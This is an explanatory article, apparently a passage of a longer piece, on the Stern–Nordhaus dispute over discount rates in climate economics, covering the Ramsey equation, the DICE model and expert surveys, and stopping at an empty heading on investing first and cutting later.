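# The dispute over the social discount rate in climate economics and whether it explains policy delay

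## What the dispute is and what it is said to explain

In climate economics, the discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists mark down future damage to compare it with money spent today. The choice of rate matters more for climate policy than for most public projects because the cost of cutting emissions falls now, while most of the benefit arrives over the following century or two. In 2006 the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed publicly about which rate to use. Stern, who had led a review for the British government, used a low rate and called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus, of Yale University, used a much higher rate and called for a modest carbon price that would rise over decades.

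The disagreement is partly about ethics and partly about what governments can learn from market interest rates, and economists have not settled it. It also bears on why governments were slow to cut emissions. One explanation attributes part of the delay to economists who, like Nordhaus, advised starting gradually.

### The economic terms

A company that burns coal to generate electricity pays for the coal but not for the harm its carbon dioxide does to farmers and coastal towns elsewhere. Economists call such harm an external cost. It falls on people outside the transaction, so the price of electricity doesn't include it. Nordhaus and Stern agreed on this much. In his Nobel acceptance speech, quoted in Business Standard, Nordhaus called climate change "a harmful unintended side-effect of economic growth", and Stern's team called it the greatest market failure the world had ever seen.

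The standard remedy is a carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) that adds the missing cost to what people pay. A government can levy it as a tax or create it by selling a limited number of permits. Either way, everyone who burns fuel has a reason to burn less, and no official has to decide who should cut what. In 2017 Nordhaus put the right tax at $30 a tonne, or about 27 cents on a US gallon of petrol, though he conceded that it could be anywhere from $6 to $93 a tonne.

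The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the present and future damage from one more tonne of emissions. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, treats it as the same thing as the optimal carbon price, at which avoiding one more tonne costs as much as the damage that tonne would have done.

Nobody can observe this number because most of the damage has yet to happen, so economists calculate it with an integrated assessment model, a computer model that joins economic growth, emissions, warming and damages. Agrawal recounts in *William Nordhaus* that Nordhaus built the first one by extending the growth theory of his teacher Robert Solow, after working with climate scientists in Vienna. His best-known version, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), dates from the early 1990s. In DICE, production causes emissions, which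 raise the concentration of greenhouse gases and warm the climate, and the warming destroys part of later production. In each period society can consume its output, invest it in more capital or spend it on cutting emissions. DICE searches for the mix over time that yields the largest total of human welfare, with later welfare discounted. Stern's team used a different model, PAGE, but in Nordhaus's view the two had the same analytical structure.

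### Present value and the Ramsey equation

The present value of a future sum is the amount today that an economist treats as equal to it. Ackerman (2007) uses a loan to explain this in *Debating Climate Economics*, a report for Friends of the Earth that mostly takes Stern's side. At 3% interest, £100 borrowed today costs £103 to repay in a year, so £103 due in a year has a present value of £100. The discount compounds over longer periods, so damage D that occurs t years from now, discounted at a yearly rate r, has a present value of D / (1 + r)^t.

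At 1.4%, the rate Ackerman derives from Stern's assumptions, $1 million of damage that will occur in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today. At 5%, roughly Nordhaus's rate, it is worth about $7,600. A government that discounts at 5% should therefore refuse to pay $10,000 now to prevent the damage, while one that discounts at 1.4% should be willing to pay $200,000. The choice of rate matters much less for nearer damage. If the same damage were ten years away, it would be worth about $870,000 at 1.4% and $614,000 at 5%. If it were two centuries away, the values would be about $62,000 and $58.

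The rate itself comes from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928. In its simplest form the Ramsey equation reads

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, that is, on goods or money. The equation includes two largely unrelated reasons for discounting a future dollar.

One reason is δ, the rate of pure time preference. It is the yearly rate at which a person's welfare counts for less only because it comes later. If δ is zero, a person born in 2150 matters exactly as much as a person alive today. At Stern's value of 0.1%, the welfare of someone living 50 years from now gets about 95% of the weight of present welfare. At 3%, the value from which Nordhaus's model started, it would get about 23% if the rate stayed constant. (In DICE it declines slowly, to about 1% after 300 years.)

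The other reason, ηg, concerns wealth. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η, the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. If η is 0, an extra dollar does the same good for everyone. If η is 1, it does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. Stern's team assumed that consumption per person would grow by 1.3% a year. Nordhaus calculated that, at this rate, average consumption would rise from $7,600 a year to $94,000 by 2200. With η at 1, even an economist who gives the people of 2200 full moral weight would conclude that an extra dollar would do them about a twelfth of the good it does now. If climate change or anything else made future people poorer than present ones, g would be negative and the discount rate would fall below δ, possibly below zero.

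With the numbers filled in, the two positions look like this:

- Stern: 0.1% + (1 × 1.3%) = 1.4%
- Nordhaus: 3% + (1 × 2%) = 5%

Stern and Nordhaus both set η at 1, so most of the gap comes from δ, and a smaller part from their different forecasts of growth. Stern chose δ and η largely by moral argument and accepted the r that followed, whereas Nordhaus began with a market return of about 5% and looked for values of δ and η that would reproduce it. Nordhaus's 5% was not unusual. Ackerman reports a guess by Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, that climate economists usually assumed a δ of 2%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, which gives a rate of 6%. At that rate, the $1 million of damage in 100 years shrinks to about $2,900.

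The vocabulary has caused some confusion because Nordhaus uses "social discount rate" for δ alone, while many economists use it for r. When he writes that Stern's social discount rate is close to zero, he means the 0.1%, not the 1.4%. In the blog post *Nordhaus on the Stern Review*, the Harvard economist Greg Mankiw (2006) shortened this to a "discount rate" of 0.1%. A reader who took that as the rate on money would badly misjudge the example, valuing the damage in 100 years at about $905,000 today. It is safer to use "pure time preference" for δ and "discount rate" for r.

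### The Stern Review and Nordhaus's reply

Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, commissioned the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* in 2005, and the government published the 700-page report on 30 October 2006. Stern had been chief economist of the World Bank and a senior Treasury official, and nothing in his career suggested that he would break with mainstream economics. Resilience's *The dangers* (2006) listed the review's key points the same day. According to that summary, unchecked climate change could cost at least 5% of world GDP each year, and more than 20% if the more dramatic predictions came true, while cutting emissions could cost around 1%. Each tonne of CO2 did at least $85 of damage, and the world could avoid emitting it for less than $25.

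According to Ackerman, the low end of the Review's 5% to 20% range covers only losses that show up in markets. A rough allowance for damage to health and the environment raises the figure to 11%, and assuming a climate more sensitive to greenhouse gases raises it to more than 14%. The 20% includes a further adjustment, which Ackerman describes as speculative, for the fact that poor countries will suffer most. Each figure is a kind of average of consumption losses over a very long future, which Stern's team expressed as an equal percentage lost every year from now on, so the 5% does not mean that the world was already losing that much. Nordhaus picked out one of the Review's gloomier scenarios, in which the average loss is under 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. A lower discount rate gives those later losses more weight in the average.

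Economists replied within days. In a comment dated 8 November, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta separated two ethical questions in Stern's calculation (Dasgupta 2006). The first, which determines δ, is how much people's well-being should count when they live later. The second, which determines η, is how society should trade off the well-being of different people, regardless of when they live. Dasgupta did not object to a δ near zero, but he thought Stern's η was too low.

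In his own reply, dated 17 November, Nordhaus welcomed the Review's emphasis on raising the price of carbon, which he found almost absent from political debate, and judged its results "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size". He objected that the size depended on an extreme assumption about pure time preference. With more conventional discounting, he argued, the case for drastic immediate cuts would disappear, and economists would return to what he called the "climate-policy ramp" of modest reductions in the near term and sharp ones later. His model gave an optimal carbon price for 2005 of about $4.70 per tonne of CO2, compared with the Review's $85.

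The reply quickly reached readers outside academic economics. Mankiw posted an excerpt on 24 November. Five days later, in *Dasgupta vs. Stern*, a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Taylor (2006) cited both Nordhaus and Dasgupta against the Review. Nordhaus (2006) came out as a working paper in December and in the *Journal of Economic Literature* the following September. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, published in the same issue, Weitzman (2007) agreed that Stern's formal model got its result mainly from a very low discount rate, but added that economists were much less sure than they supposed about which rate to use.

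Nordhaus shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for bringing climate change into the analysis of long-run growth. He died at his home in Connecticut on 30 October 2026, aged 85, as Origo's *Meghalt a Nobel-díjas közgazdász* (2026) reported from Yale's announcement. His death came exactly twenty years after the release of the Stern Review. Its authors stood by their conclusions in an anniversary article in Prospect, but wrote that the possible catastrophes now looked so severe that expressing the loss as a percentage of GDP, as their headline had done, "seems spurious".

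### The explanation for delay, in four links

The charge against Nordhaus's kind of economics is that it did practical harm, because it gave governments a respectable reason to wait. Put as a chain of causes, the explanation has four links:

1. The models that economists used to study climate policy had a high discount rate.
2. The high rate made gradual action optimal in those models.
3. That advice reached governments.
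4. Governments delayed because of it.

Each of these can fail while the others hold, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

The claim that the models used a high rate is the easiest to check, since economists publish their assumptions, although "high" needs a standard of comparison. It is harder to establish that the rate produced the gradual path, because a model can combine a high rate with low estimates of damage or an assumption that cutting emissions will get cheaper, and either of these could favour a slow start on its own. Economists can test this by changing only the rate and seeing how far the path moves.

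Testing the claim that the advice reached governments requires a different kind of evidence, such as official guidance, testimony and the calculations behind particular rules. Economists can agree for years without ministers being aware of it. Officials may also take their discount rates from general guidance on public spending that is not based on climate models.

The last link is the hardest to establish, because a government can receive the advice and delay for some other reason, or decide first and seek economic support afterwards. When President George W. Bush announced in March 2001 that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set binding limits on the emissions of rich countries, he objected that it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and that it would seriously harm the US economy. The second objection was economic, but Nordhaus could find no economic analysis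 behind the decision. Nordhaus also described other obstacles at the Nobel banquet in 2018, where he cited the need for new technologies and for international institutions that promote cooperation, as well as "the financial interests of polluters" and the "ludicrous arguments" of some politicians.

"Delay" also has to be measured against some standard, such as Stern's programme or Nordhaus's more gradual path. Nordhaus argued in 2006 that even his path would require far larger reductions than the world was then making. By October 2018 he was warning that the carbon price needed to reach climate targets would rise because policies had been delayed, according to The Irish Times' *Nobel laureate shows failure on carbon tax policy likely to be costly* (2018). Explaining why a government did less than either man recommended is different from explaining why it followed Nordhaus rather than Stern.

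Whether the dispute explains policy delay is also a separate question from who was right about the rate. Nordhaus could have chosen a bad rate and had no influence on policy, or chosen a good one and still have given a justification to politicians who wanted to wait.

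## Why Stern and Nordhaus chose different discount rates

Stern used a discount rate of 1.4% and Nordhaus used 5%, largely because they disagreed over whether to set δ and η by moral argument or by observed behaviour.

### From ethics to a percentage

Both men's models rank policies by adding up the welfare of successive generations. If U(C) is the welfare a generation gets from average consumption C, the total is

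W = U(C₀) + U(C₁)/(1 + δ) + U(C₂)/(1 + δ)² + …

Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, derives the discount rate from this sum by imagining a swap. Suppose people this year give up one unit of consumption. How much must people next year receive for W to stay the same? They need more than one unit, because their welfare has a weight of only 1/(1 + δ) and because, if consumption has grown by g, each extra unit does them less good. In the welfare function that Stern and Nordhaus both use, the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/C^η, so growth of g divides it by (1 + g)^η. The swap leaves W unchanged when

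1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η

For small rates this is nearly the same as r = δ + ηg. Anyone who recommends a discount rate within this framework has therefore taken a position on δ, η and future growth, perhaps without noticing.

### Stern's 1.4%

Stern accepted one reason for a positive δ, that future people may not exist. If humanity faces the same small risk of extinction every year, a planner who wants to maximize expected total welfare should discount later welfare at a rate equal to that risk. At Stern's 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction within a century is almost 10%. Nordhaus thought extinction estimates "only vaguely justified" this figure, but doubling it would have raised Stern's discount rate, r, only from 1.4% to 1.5%.

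Stern set his other parameter, η, to 1, so a 1% loss counts the same for someone who lives on $360 a year as for someone who lives on $36,000. According to Dasgupta, Stern took this value from studies of consumer behaviour but ignored such behaviour and followed moral philosophers when he chose δ. Dasgupta called the combination "neither good economics nor good philosophy". He also pointed out that Stern had derived an η of 2 from British income tax rates in 1976.

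Setting η at 1 makes the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate equal to δ, however fast the economy grows. Subtracting g from both sides of the Ramsey equation gives r − g = δ + (η − 1)g, and the last term is zero when η is 1. Because Stern's δ is close to zero, a loss of 5% of GDP in a hundred years is then worth nearly 5% of GDP today. Weitzman used this to reduce the dispute to whether the world should give up 1% of GDP now to prevent a loss of 5% of GDP a century from now. With Stern's parameters, the benefit is 4.5 times the cost. With growth of 2% and the 6% discount rate that Weitzman attributed to most climate economists, it is about a tenth of the cost.

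### Nordhaus's 5%

Nordhaus started from a return on capital of 5% a year and growth in consumption per person of 2%. That leaves one equation with two unknowns:

5% = δ + (η × 2%)

If η is 1, δ has to be 3%; if η is 2, δ has to be 1%; and if η is 2.5, δ has to be zero. All three pairs fit the observed return equally well, so it cannot be used to determine which is right.

Nordhaus's reason for choosing η = 1 had little to do with ethics. When he built DICE, the software could not find a solution with other welfare functions. With η fixed at 1, the market return then forced δ up to 3%. Critics have attacked that 3% as a judgement that people born later matter less, and it does have that effect in the model, but it came from fitting data with a convenient function. By 2006 better software let him try other pairs, and he found that a δ of 0.1% fitted the same data if η was 2.25. (The figure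 differs slightly from 2.5 because the full model includes population growth and a changing growth rate.)

Treating all generations equally therefore doesn't by itself produce a low discount rate. A planner can accept Stern's δ and still discount at 5% if the planner cares enough about inequality and expects future people to be richer. Nordhaus objected mainly to Stern's combination of a near-zero δ with an η of 1, which implies a return far below the one Nordhaus observed.

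Nordhaus's 5% is one choice among several market returns, because he set aside taxes, risk premiums and the puzzle of why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. Researchers who estimate the parameters country by country also get very different discount rates. A table in *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024) gives two published estimates for Brazil, 4.4% and 11.9%, and two for Argentina, 3.0% and 7.2%. δ is close to 1% in all four estimates, so the differences come mostly from η and growth.

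### Equal weight for later generations

Stern's δ follows a tradition older than climate economics. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting future welfare "is ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou had already blamed the preference for earlier pleasures on faulty foresight, and Roy Harrod of Oxford later attributed it to greed. Dasgupta remarks that Ramsey's sentence states a belief without an argument, and refers readers to the philosopher John Broome for the arguments.

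The main argument for a near-zero rate of pure time preference (δ) is that a date of birth is no reason to count someone's welfare for less. A δ of 2%, which Dasgupta describes as routine in economics, gives people 35 years from now half the weight of people today. He finds that hard to justify. A related argument rests on what people would choose if they did not know which generation they would belong to. Someone with an equal chance of belonging to any generation would have no reason to favour the early ones, except that the later ones might never exist, which leaves extinction risk as the only ground for a positive δ.

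Nordhaus replied that Stern had presented one ethical theory as if it were the only one. A society might instead aim to leave each generation at least as much capital as it inherited, counting nature and knowledge as capital. Or it might try to make the poorest generation as well off as possible, which would mean consuming more now, since later generations will probably be richer. These theories compete with Stern's and are compatible with a range of discount rates. But they don't support Nordhaus's rate in particular, because none of them gives a reason to take 3% off a person's welfare for each year before that person is born.

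He made better use of a warning from Tjalling Koopmans, an economist who studied the mathematics of discounting in the 1960s. Koopmans thought nobody should fix δ on principle before working out what the choice implies. (He also proved that any ranking of endless futures that meets a few natural conditions must include some impatience, however slight.) In several of the objections to Stern, critics apply this warning by deriving a consequence of his parameters and asking whether anyone could accept it.

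### The other uses of the money

Nordhaus's positive case starts from the productivity of capital. A dollar invested at 5% grows to about $131 in a century, while at 1.4% it grows to about $4. If a dollar spent on cutting emissions prevents $20 of damage a hundred years from now, the project passes easily at a 1.4% discount rate. Nordhaus would reject it, because the same dollar put into factories, schools or research, including research on clean energy, could leave the same descendants $131. Thomas Schelling similarly argued that rich countries should first help poor ones build up their economies and deal with the climate later, when everyone has more money.

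The argument holds only if someone makes the other investment and keeps reinvesting the proceeds for a hundred years. If a government rejects the emission cut and its citizens spend the money on themselves, their descendants get neither the $20 nor the $131.

Dasgupta's more technical objection is that the return on capital equals the right discount rate only in an economy that already saves as much as it should. If it saves too little, capital earns more than the rate at which society ought to discount consumption. Analysts should then discount at the lower rate but count each dollar taken out of investment as more than a dollar, since it would have produced a stream of later consumption. This only partly supports Stern. With a 4% return, growth of 1.3% and Stern's parameters, a dollar taken from investment is worth roughly $26 of consumption under Dasgupta's formula. At Stern's rate, a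 climate policy could pass a cost-benefit test if people paid for it by consuming less, but fail if they paid for it by cutting other investment.

Market returns also leave out the external cost of emissions. Dasgupta thinks the social return on some energy-intensive investment may be negative once this cost is included, which makes market returns an awkward benchmark for climate policy.

Nordhaus's approach also has a democratic appeal, since it takes δ and η from how people save, borrow and vote rather than from philosophers. Broome objected that democracy involves debate and deliberation as well as voting, and that interest rates are no substitute. Dasgupta was impatient with the democratic argument and doubted that taxpayers would recognise themselves in it. He worried that the models treat one person at two ages in the same way as two different people. If someone borrows at a high rate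 to buy a car this year, we learn something about how she trades her own present against her own future, but very little about how much she thinks a stranger born in 2150 should count. Yet Dasgupta also thought that economists had no right to impose a δ on citizens who disagreed after hearing the argument, and he recommended showing them the results for several values.

### How much a consistent Stern would save

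If Stern's parameters are right, they should apply to everything society leaves to the future, not only the climate. When Nordhaus lowered δ to 0.1% in DICE and left η at 1, the world's net saving rate in the model almost doubled, and consumption fell by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year. He asked who would bear the cuts, since taking them from India and Africa would be unfair, and taking them from Americans alone would remove four-fifths of American consumption.

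Dasgupta got a more extreme result from a simpler model. If output depends only on accumulated wealth, which earns a constant return R, the best share of output to save is approximately

(R − δ) / (ηR)

With a 4% return and Stern's parameters, the saving rate comes to 97%. People would live on 3% of what they produced so that much richer descendants could have more. Stern answered that the figure came from a very artificial model. Dasgupta agreed, but said that only simple models let economists see which parameter is responsible. The economist Brad DeLong criticized the model more specifically for leaving out technological progress that occurs without saving. DICE does include technological change, which may be why its saving rate doubles instead of absorbing almost all income.

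A defender of Stern could accept that the world saves far too little, which some people may believe but no government acts on. Alternatively, the defender could apply the low rate to climate policy alone. Nordhaus called this roundabout, because a government that wants to keep warming below a dangerous level can adopt that limit directly instead of adjusting a discount rate until the model produces it. This is a fair point about method, but the limit also needs a justification, and concern for later generations is presumably part of it.

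A third possibility is to raise η. With δ still at 0.1%, the best saving rate in Dasgupta's formula falls to 49% when η is 2, 32% when it is 3 and 24% when it is 4. So the objection shows that Stern's values for δ and η together have an implausible consequence, but it does little to undermine impartiality between generations.

### Small losses in the far future

Nordhaus also tested Stern's parameters on a hypothetical case in which scientists discover a flaw in the climate system that will cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onward. In his 2006 working paper, he calculated that the parameters would justify a single payment now of 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove the flaw. He called this "completely absurd".

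The large number comes from adding up small losses over many centuries, as a rough calculation shows. When η is 1, losing 0.01% of consumption does the same harm in every year, however rich people have become, and only δ reduces its weight. If each year weighs 0.1% less than the one before and population stays constant, the losses from 2200 onward add up to about 8% of a year's consumption. A larger future population would raise the figure. Half of the 8% comes from losses after about 2890, so the recommendation depends on both the damage and the economy continuing for many centuries beyond any forecast.

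Nordhaus argued that uncertainty makes the problem worse. If there were only a 10% chance that the flaw existed, Stern's parameters would still justify paying almost 2% of current income to remove it, and nearly as much if it started in 2400 instead of 2200. Small changes in guesses about the distant future would greatly change decisions today. He added that governments that reasoned this way about security might start wars now over a shift in the balance of power two centuries ahead.

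Someone who believes in impartiality can reply that the loss looks trivial only because the example states it per year. The loss continues for as long as people exist, and a small harm to an immense number of people may be a large harm. A willingness to pay $7 trillion also doesn't mean that anyone should pay it today. Nordhaus expected scientists to refine such estimates over the coming decades, so with almost two hundred years to spare, a sensible planner would wait for the refined estimates. But here too the result depends heavily on η. With η at 2 and δ still at 0.1%, the 8% falls to about 0.05%.

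### Richer descendants

The most natural objection for a non-economist is probably that Stern asks poorer people today to help richer people in the future. Nordhaus pointed out that even with the 13.8% loss in one of the Review's more pessimistic scenarios, average consumption in 2200 would be $81,000 a year, more than ten times today's level.

Stern's discount rate already allows for future people being richer through the ηg term, but the size of this adjustment depends on η. If η were 2 instead of Stern's 1, an extra dollar in 2200 would be worth about 1/150 as much as one today, rather than 1/12.

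Dasgupta, who shares Stern's view of δ, thinks η should be well above 1. To test his intuition, he compared two people who live on $360 and $36,000 a year. If η is 2, taking 1% of the poor person's consumption is as bad as taking 50% of the rich person's. If η is 3, it is as bad as taking 93%. Some readers will find even 50% too much. Dasgupta himself distrusted the test because opinions about redistribution also reflect worries about incentives. He gave more weight to the saving rates, and suggested values of η between 2 and 3 or even higher. With δ near zero and Stern's growth forecast, values from 2 to 3 give a discount rate of 2.6% to 3.9%, roughly two to three times Stern's.

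But a higher η doesn't always favour waiting. Averages hide the poor people in the tropics who will very likely suffer most from warming. If a group's consumption is falling by 1% a year, an η of 2 and a δ of zero give a discount rate of minus 2%, so future losses count for more than present ones. Dasgupta noted that the economies of several African countries shrank between 1970 and 2000.

Schelling objected that if rich countries cared so much about poor people in the future, they would presumably give more aid to poor people now, and they give very little. Dasgupta replied that rich countries are largely responsible for the warming that will harm poor people in the future, whereas poverty today has many causes, including bad government that outsiders cannot easily fix. The reply has some force, but if responsibility for harm is what justifies early action, the Ramsey equation leaves out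 that justification, because neither δ nor η represents it.

### Duties to people who are closer

Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. The economists Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn argued in 2007 that people might similarly owe more to nearer generations than to distant ones, in which case Stern was wrong to treat strict impartiality as the only respectable view.

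Kenneth Arrow had proposed a formula for this kind of partiality, in which each generation gives itself a higher weight than later generations but weights all later generations equally. Under Arrow's rule, people living in 2200 count as much to us as people living in 2100, whereas with a constant δ of 3% a year they count about a nineteenth as much. A more gradual version could give children more weight than grandchildren, but the weights would have to level off eventually, because people born in 2200 and people born in 2300 are both strangers to everyone now alive. Partiality can therefore support some discounting of welfare, but not a discount that compounds for centuries.

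Dasgupta rejected Arrow's formula for another reason. He thought partiality belonged in private life, and that public officials should not apply it to decisions about a shared atmosphere. The boundary between private and public is less clear than he suggests, since governments routinely put their own citizens before foreigners and few voters object.

Weitzman rejected Stern's parameters, describing the near-zero δ as a minority and paternalistic view and η = 1 as the lowest value in almost any economist's range. But he thought Stern might be right to want early action, for reasons the Review's formal model didn't capture. Spending to cut emissions might be worthwhile as insurance against a small chance of ruin, even if it was a poor way to transfer consumption from the present to a richer future.

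### What experts now recommend

In 2001, five years before the Review, Weitzman published a survey of 2,160 economists in 49 countries, who each gave their best estimate of the discount rate for long-term environmental projects. The average was just under 4%. Dasgupta did not reply to the questionnaire, because a single discount rate for three hundred years makes sense only if the growth rate is also constant over that time.

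*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed a smaller and more specialised group of just over 200 experts, and asked about the components of the discount rate as well as the total. The median recommended rate was 2%. An earlier version of the paper reported a mean of 2.27%, with answers from 0 to 10%. More than three-quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable, and over 90% accepted some rate between 1% and 3%.

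Their views on δ varied more. According to the passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018), the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. The experts also wanted to give ethical considerations more weight than observed returns, although most thought both should count. On each of these questions, the typical expert was between Stern and Nordhaus but closer to Stern.

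The survey asked for a risk-free rate, whereas Nordhaus's 5% was a return on capital in general, part of which compensates investors for risk. Some of the gap between 2% and 5% therefore comes from measuring different things. Rates within the range that the experts accept also give very different present values. A million dollars of damage in a hundred years is worth about $370,000 today at 1% and about $52,000 at 3%.

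Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found that philosophers who work on discounting also strongly supported a 2% rate. The survey included only 29 philosophers, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, so it is weak evidence about philosophers in general. The two professions also reached 2% for different reasons. The philosophers had their own views about how climate economics should handle ethics between generations, and one held that people may, and sometimes must, give more weight to those who are near and dear to them. Most of the economists did not use even the simple Ramsey equation when they recommended a rate. The agreement on 2% is useful to a government that needs a number, but many experts who find that rate acceptable still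 disagree about δ and η.

Discount rates in published research have changed less than expert opinion. Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, analysed 14,152 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 446 papers. The values of δ used in these estimates cluster at 0, 1%, 1.5% and 3%, and on the whole imply more impatience than the economists and philosophers in recent surveys recommend. Tol cautions that those surveys are small and unrepresentative.

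### Why uncertainty lowers the long-run rate

Suppose a government thinks Stern and Nordhaus are equally likely to be right. Because it cares about the expected present value of the damage, it should calculate the present value at each of their rates and average the two results. This gives a different answer from discounting at the average of their rates, 3.2%.

| Damage of $1 million occurs in | Value at 1.4% | Value at 5% | Average value | Equivalent single rate |
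|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $870,000 | $614,000 | $742,000 | 3.0% |
| 100 years | $249,000 | $7,600 | $128,000 | 2.1% |
| 200 years | $62,000 | $58 | $31,000 | 1.8% |

After a century the 5% calculation contributes almost nothing to the average, so the result depends almost entirely on the 1.4% calculation. Weitzman proved in general that the equivalent rate keeps falling towards the lowest rate the government considers possible. The answers to his 2001 survey roughly followed a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long tail of high rates, for which the equivalent rate in year t is α/(β + t). With the values that fit his data, α = 1.78 and β = 45.1, the rate starts at about 3.9% and falls to 1.2% by year 100.

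The mathematics is sound, but what it applies to is open to dispute. If the experts are all estimating the same unknown fact, such as the future return on capital, a large survey narrows the uncertainty, and the rate should fall much less than the spread of individual answers suggests. If they are expressing different values, the spread doesn't shrink as more people answer. But then the government is deciding how to combine conflicting views rather than facing uncertainty, and averaging present values gives the patient experts most of the influence over the distant future.

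Dasgupta also objected to Weitzman's later version, in which the uncertainty is about growth, because it assumes that growth will be constant at some unknown rate. He offered a simpler reason for the discount rate to fall. If δ is zero, η is 2 and economists expect growth to slow from 2% a year to zero, the discount rate falls from 4% to zero without any disagreement about values.

### Asking the public

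Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, extended Weitzman's idea from economists to ordinary people. They calculated a δ and an η for each of 79,273 people in 76 countries, using survey answers about giving up money today for more in a year and about choosing between safer and riskier lotteries. At the world's recent growth of 1.7% a year, the average δ of 3.4% and average η of 2.2 imply a discount rate of about 7%, well above Nordhaus's.

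They then calculated the social cost of carbon. Using the average person's preferences, they got about $1.50 per tonne of CO2. When they calculated a separate figure for each respondent and averaged the results, they got about $8.30, 5.6 times as much. As in the table, the average is higher because impatient people's figures cannot fall below zero, while a patient minority's very high figures pull it up.

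Dong and his co-authors used survey answers about private choices over a single year, which do not directly measure what the public thinks about later generations. They stretched the answers so that the 5th and 95th percentiles matched those of the roughly 200 economists in Drupp's survey. The whole effect depends on the spread of opinion, so it comes partly from the economists. They acknowledge that they had to assume, and could not test, that people who are impatient about their own money are also impatient on society's behalf.

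Even if one accepts these numbers, it isn't obvious which one a democratic government should use. About three-quarters of the respondents have preferences that imply a carbon price below the $8.30 average. The median respondent's price is about $1.90, which is roughly what would win a simple vote.

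## How a discount rate produces a gradual carbon price

Nordhaus got his advice to start low and tighten later from DICE, and the model's equations show where the discount rate comes in.

### The steps in DICE

The most recent version is DICE-2023, which Barrage and Nordhaus set out in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (2024). It treats the world as one economy under a single imaginary planner and moves forward from 2020 in steps of five years. In each step, output Q depends on capital (K), the labour force (L) and productivity (A):

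Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) · A · K^γ · L^(1−γ)

Ω is the share of output that warming destroys, Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions, and γ determines how strongly output responds to extra capital. Barrage and Nordhaus take population from UN projections and fix productivity growth in advance, so people in DICE become much richer over the century almost regardless of climate policy.

The planner's investment adds to the capital available in the next step. CO2 emissions per dollar of output fall by 1.5% a year at first, even without a climate policy, and the planner can pay to prevent a further share of emissions, μ. The remaining CO2 goes into the air. Oceans and plants absorb some of it, but the fraction they absorb shrinks as total past emissions grow. Doubling the CO2 in the air eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. Because the oceans heat up slowly, only about 1.8 °C of that warming has occurred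 when steadily rising CO2 reaches double its starting level.

Damage grows with the square of warming, reaching 3.1% of output at 3 °C and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. Warming from 1 °C to 2 °C therefore costs about 1% of output, while warming from 3 °C to 4 °C costs about 2.4%.

The cost of cutting emissions also rises faster than the cut itself:

Λ = θ₁ · μ^θ₂

Here θ₁ is the cost of eliminating all emissions, which Barrage and Nordhaus put at 11% of output in 2020 and 2.7% in 2100. The carbon prices and emission cuts they publish imply that θ₂ is about 2.6. With that exponent, cutting emissions by half costs a sixth as much as eliminating them, and cutting the first tenth costs almost nothing.

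Finally, the model adds up discounted welfare, weighting each period by its population, for which L also stands:

W = Σ L(t) · U(c(t)) / (1 + δ)^t, where U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1 − η)

and c is consumption per person. (When η is 1, U is the logarithm of c.) A solver adjusts the saving rate and μ in every period until no further change would increase W. It does this with perfect foresight, as *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* points out, so the planner of 2020 already knows what clean energy will cost in 2080 and how much harm each degree will do.

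### Why the price starts low and rises

*The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* notes that in every period DICE sets the cost of preventing one more tonne of emissions equal to the damage that tonne would do. The damage is a present value, so it depends on the discount rate, r.

In the standard version of the model, r follows from δ, η and growth through the Ramsey equation. It affects saving as well as the value placed on future damages. The planner invests until one more dollar of capital earns r, so a dollar spent on cutting emissions has to benefit the future at least as much as a dollar invested in capital.

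As a simplified example, suppose that a tonne of CO2 emitted today does $1 of damage next year, and that the damage then grows by 2% a year with the economy, forever. The carbon price equals the present value of that damage, which is $1 / (r − 2%), where r is the discount rate. The price is about $33 at a discount rate of 5% and $100 at 3%. A tonne emitted 50 years later does about 2.7 times as much damage, because the economy is 2.7 times as large, so its price is about $90 even if the rate is still 5%.

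The carbon price in DICE also rises because each extra degree of warming does more harm than the one before, and because the hottest years get closer over time, so their damages are discounted less. As clean technology gets cheaper, a given carbon price cuts emissions more. On the path that maximises W in DICE-2023, the planner prevents 39% of emissions in 2050 and 84% in 2100.

The carbon price would therefore rise at any plausible discount rate. A high rate makes it start lower and climb faster, as Barrage and Nordhaus found when they ran the model at constant rates:

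| Discount rate | Social cost of carbon in 2020, per tonne of CO2 | In 2050 | Average yearly rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $32 | $74 | 2.8% |
| 4% | $49 | $107 | 2.6% |
| 3% | $87 | $172 | 2.3% |
| 2% | $176 | $302 | 1.8% |
| 1% | $485 | $695 | 1.2% |

Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 1% in DICE multiplies the 2020 carbon price by fifteen. At 2%, which most experts on discounting find acceptable, limiting warming to 2 °C passes a cost-benefit test that it fails at the model's usual rate. The discount rate therefore has a very large effect in DICE on how fast to begin cutting emissions, though a model with other assumptions about damages or technology could respond differently.

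### Invest first, cut later

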